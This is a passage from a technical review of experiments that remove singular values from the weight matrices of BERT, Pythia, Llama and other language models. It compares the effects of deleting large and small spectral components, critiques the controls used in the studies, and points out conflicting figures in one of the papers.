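Staats and colleagues tested whether this difference explains the conflict. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed one tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no difference beyond the variation between five training runs, but removing it afterwards sharply lowered accuracy. Removing the largest tenth seriously reduced accuracy in both cases.

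The February 2025 version of the paper concludes that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning refines the model in those directions. The experiment does not fully support this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage if the values are removed before it but not if they are removed afterwards. The results could therefore be the same even if the smallest values were equally important in the pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the Pythia experiment, the smallest tenth of the MLP values also mattered in a model without fine-tuning. Removing the smallest values from both models in the same way, with no further training, would separate the two explanations.

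The abstract of the final version claims more narrowly that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. The earlier version also warns that compressing an aligned model (one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers) could remove its alignment. The concern is reasonable, but fine-tuning BERT on yes-or-no questions does not test it.

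### When removing small components helps

Sharma, Ash and Misra's method, LASER, replaces selected weight matrices with lower-rank copies without retraining the model. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a kind of denoising that can improve particular factual or reasoning behaviours.

When a model answered a question correctly only after the cut, its original answer was usually a very common word, such as "the" or "of". The removed components may have been pushing the model towards generic words and hiding an answer that the larger components already favoured.

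These improvements show that small components do influence the model's answers, since removing them changes those answers. LASER searches for particular matrices where a cut helps, while in the Pythia experiments Staats and colleagues cut every matrix of a type at once. Most cuts could be harmful even if a search over layers finds a few that improve one task.

### Deleting the top 1% of directions

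To test the large end of the spectrum, Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1% of directions, which they call the upper tail, in 9 to 12 layers of four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini. In an attention head with 128 inner dimensions, this removes two directions from each matrix. The deleted directions hold 31–41% of the energy, depending on the model.

They chose the layers from the weights alone, before looking at any test scores. Their rule favoured layers with heavy-tailed spectra, so the results may not apply to layers whose spectra are closer to noise.

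The main experiment changed only the query and key matrices. The table gives Llama's average score on five reasoning benchmarks.

| Edit | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | – |
| Delete the top 1% of directions | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Leave them in place and add random directions with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Replace them with random directions that have the same singular values | 50.9 | 7.0 |
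| Add noise outside the top directions, matched for activation size and attention-score variance | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Delete the same number of smallest directions | 57.3 | 0.6 |

In all 20 combinations of the four models and five benchmarks, deleting the top directions did more damage than the average of five random perturbations with the same rank and energy as the deleted part. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of them. Neither rank nor energy can therefore explain the difference by itself.

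Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell steadily as Shihab and colleagues shrank the model's top singular values. This supports the main result and suggests that reducing these values does damage even when they aren't set to zero.

| Remaining share of each top singular value | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 57.8 |
| 75% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 46.8 |
| 25% | 38.6 |
| 0% | 32.7 |

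An instruction-tuned version of Llama fell from 79.1 to 55.6 on the same problems, compared with 77.8 after a random perturbation.

Shihab and colleagues also addressed the problem that the edit changes a head's query and key matrices separately, although the head acts through their product, the QK matrix. On average, only 44–52% of the resulting change to the QK matrix lay in that matrix's top directions, depending on the model. When they chose the two edits together, the share rose to 72–79% and the average scores fell by a further 2.6 to 3.2 points. The top directions of the separate matrices are therefore only a rough guide to those of the product.

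Llama scored 57.9 on GSM8K after deletion of the half of its query and key directions with the smallest singular values. When Shihab and colleagues also scaled up the remaining values to restore the original energy, it scored 58.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs, which they do not treat as an improvement. This test changed the query and key matrices, so it does not contradict the findings on Pythia, where the smallest values stood out in the MLP matrices.

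### How far to trust the intervention study

The random perturbations match the deletion in weight energy, but not in how much they change the layer's outputs. If the top directions lie along the main directions of the inputs, deleting them changes the outputs far more than a random perturbation of equal energy would. The noise in the fifth row of the results table is a better control, but it matches the size of the activations after the edit, not how far the edit moved them, and these can differ greatly. A stricter control would match the energy of the weight change after multiplying it by C^½.

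The fourth row is hard to explain. Replacing the top directions with random ones seems to recover 15.8 of the 22.8 points lost by deleting them, even though the replacement also removes the originals and so should do at least roughly as much damage. The random directions might help by restoring the missing energy, but scaling up the remaining directions did not help on GSM8K, where accuracy after deletion was 32.7 without rescaling and 31.9 with it.

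Two other sets of numbers in the paper conflict:

- The average loss from editing Llama's query and key matrices is 22.8 in one table and 19.5 in another.
- A slice with 1% of the directions, 89–90% of the way along the spectrum, reportedly holds 3.8–6.8% of the energy. If the values run from largest to smallest, such a slice cannot hold more than about 1.1%.

Deleting the top directions from both the attention and MLP matrices lowered Llama's average reasoning score by 27.4 points, almost half of its original score, but raised perplexity on ordinary text (WikiText) by a surprisingly small 0.22. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of singular values raised perplexity substantially for every matrix type, but this removed ten times as many directions and affected every layer, so both findings could be right. Shihab and colleagues suggest that the top directions help a model find relevant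 earlier tokens and keep track of which value belongs to which name. On a long-text test of which name a word refers to, editing only the query and key matrices lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 61.8. The large gap between the main deletion and the random perturbations makes some real effect likely, but its exact size needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### Limits of removal tests

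If removing part of a weight matrix harms the network's performance, the network was using that part, but the part does not necessarily contain anything learned in training. Staats and colleagues demonstrate this in an appendix to the February 2025 version of their paper, using small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

One experiment compared a normally trained network with one trained in the lazy regime, where the weights stay very close to their random starting values. Multiplying the second network's final scores by 15 made its training lazy, because tiny changes in the weights then had a large effect on the predictions. The lazy network reached 44% accuracy and the normal one 53%. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values hardly affected the normal network but clearly harmed the lazy one, even though the lazy network's weights contained much less learned structure.

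In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then removed singular values amounting to 80% of the total from the first two layers of each network. The frozen network's accuracy fell to chance, while the fully trained network still reached 50%. The later layers had learned to use the frozen layers' particular random outputs, even though the frozen layers had learned nothing.

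A removal test on a language model can therefore give the same result for a learned direction and for a random one that later layers have come to depend on. Repeating the test at several points during training could help distinguish them by showing whether the damage grows as the direction moves away from its starting value.

Removing singular values also changes the scale of a matrix, which matters most in attention. A token whose attention score is 4 points above another's receives about 55 times as much attention. If a removal halves all the scores, the ratio falls to about 7, even though the order of the tokens stays the same. Rescaling the remaining weights can test for this effect, but it also amplifies every direction left in the matrix, including unhelpful ones.

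Setting a singular value to zero removes the average of its contribution to the output as well as the variation around that average. If the input's component along the right singular vector v averages 10 and varies by only 1, most of the change is a fixed shift in the output. Replacing the contribution with its average instead of zero would show whether the network's performance depends on the variation.

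The losses from separate removals also don't add up to the loss from removing everything at once. When Shihab and colleagues edited nine Llama layers one at a time, the GSM8K losses ranged from 4.9 to 21.2 points and summed to 99.5, but editing all nine together reduced the score by only 34.3 points. The loss from editing one layer is therefore not that layer's share of the total. The combined loss can also be larger than the sum. If two directions have the same function, removing either one may do little harm, while removing both may do a lot.

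Every removal needs a matched random removal for comparison, and what the comparison tests depends on what is matched. Suppose the top two of a head's 128 singular directions carry 40% of the energy in its output. Matching the number of directions, by removing two at random, tests whether the top two matter more than typical ones. Matching the energy, by removing random directions until 40% of it is gone (about 51 directions on average), tests whether the top two matter more than expected from their energy alone.
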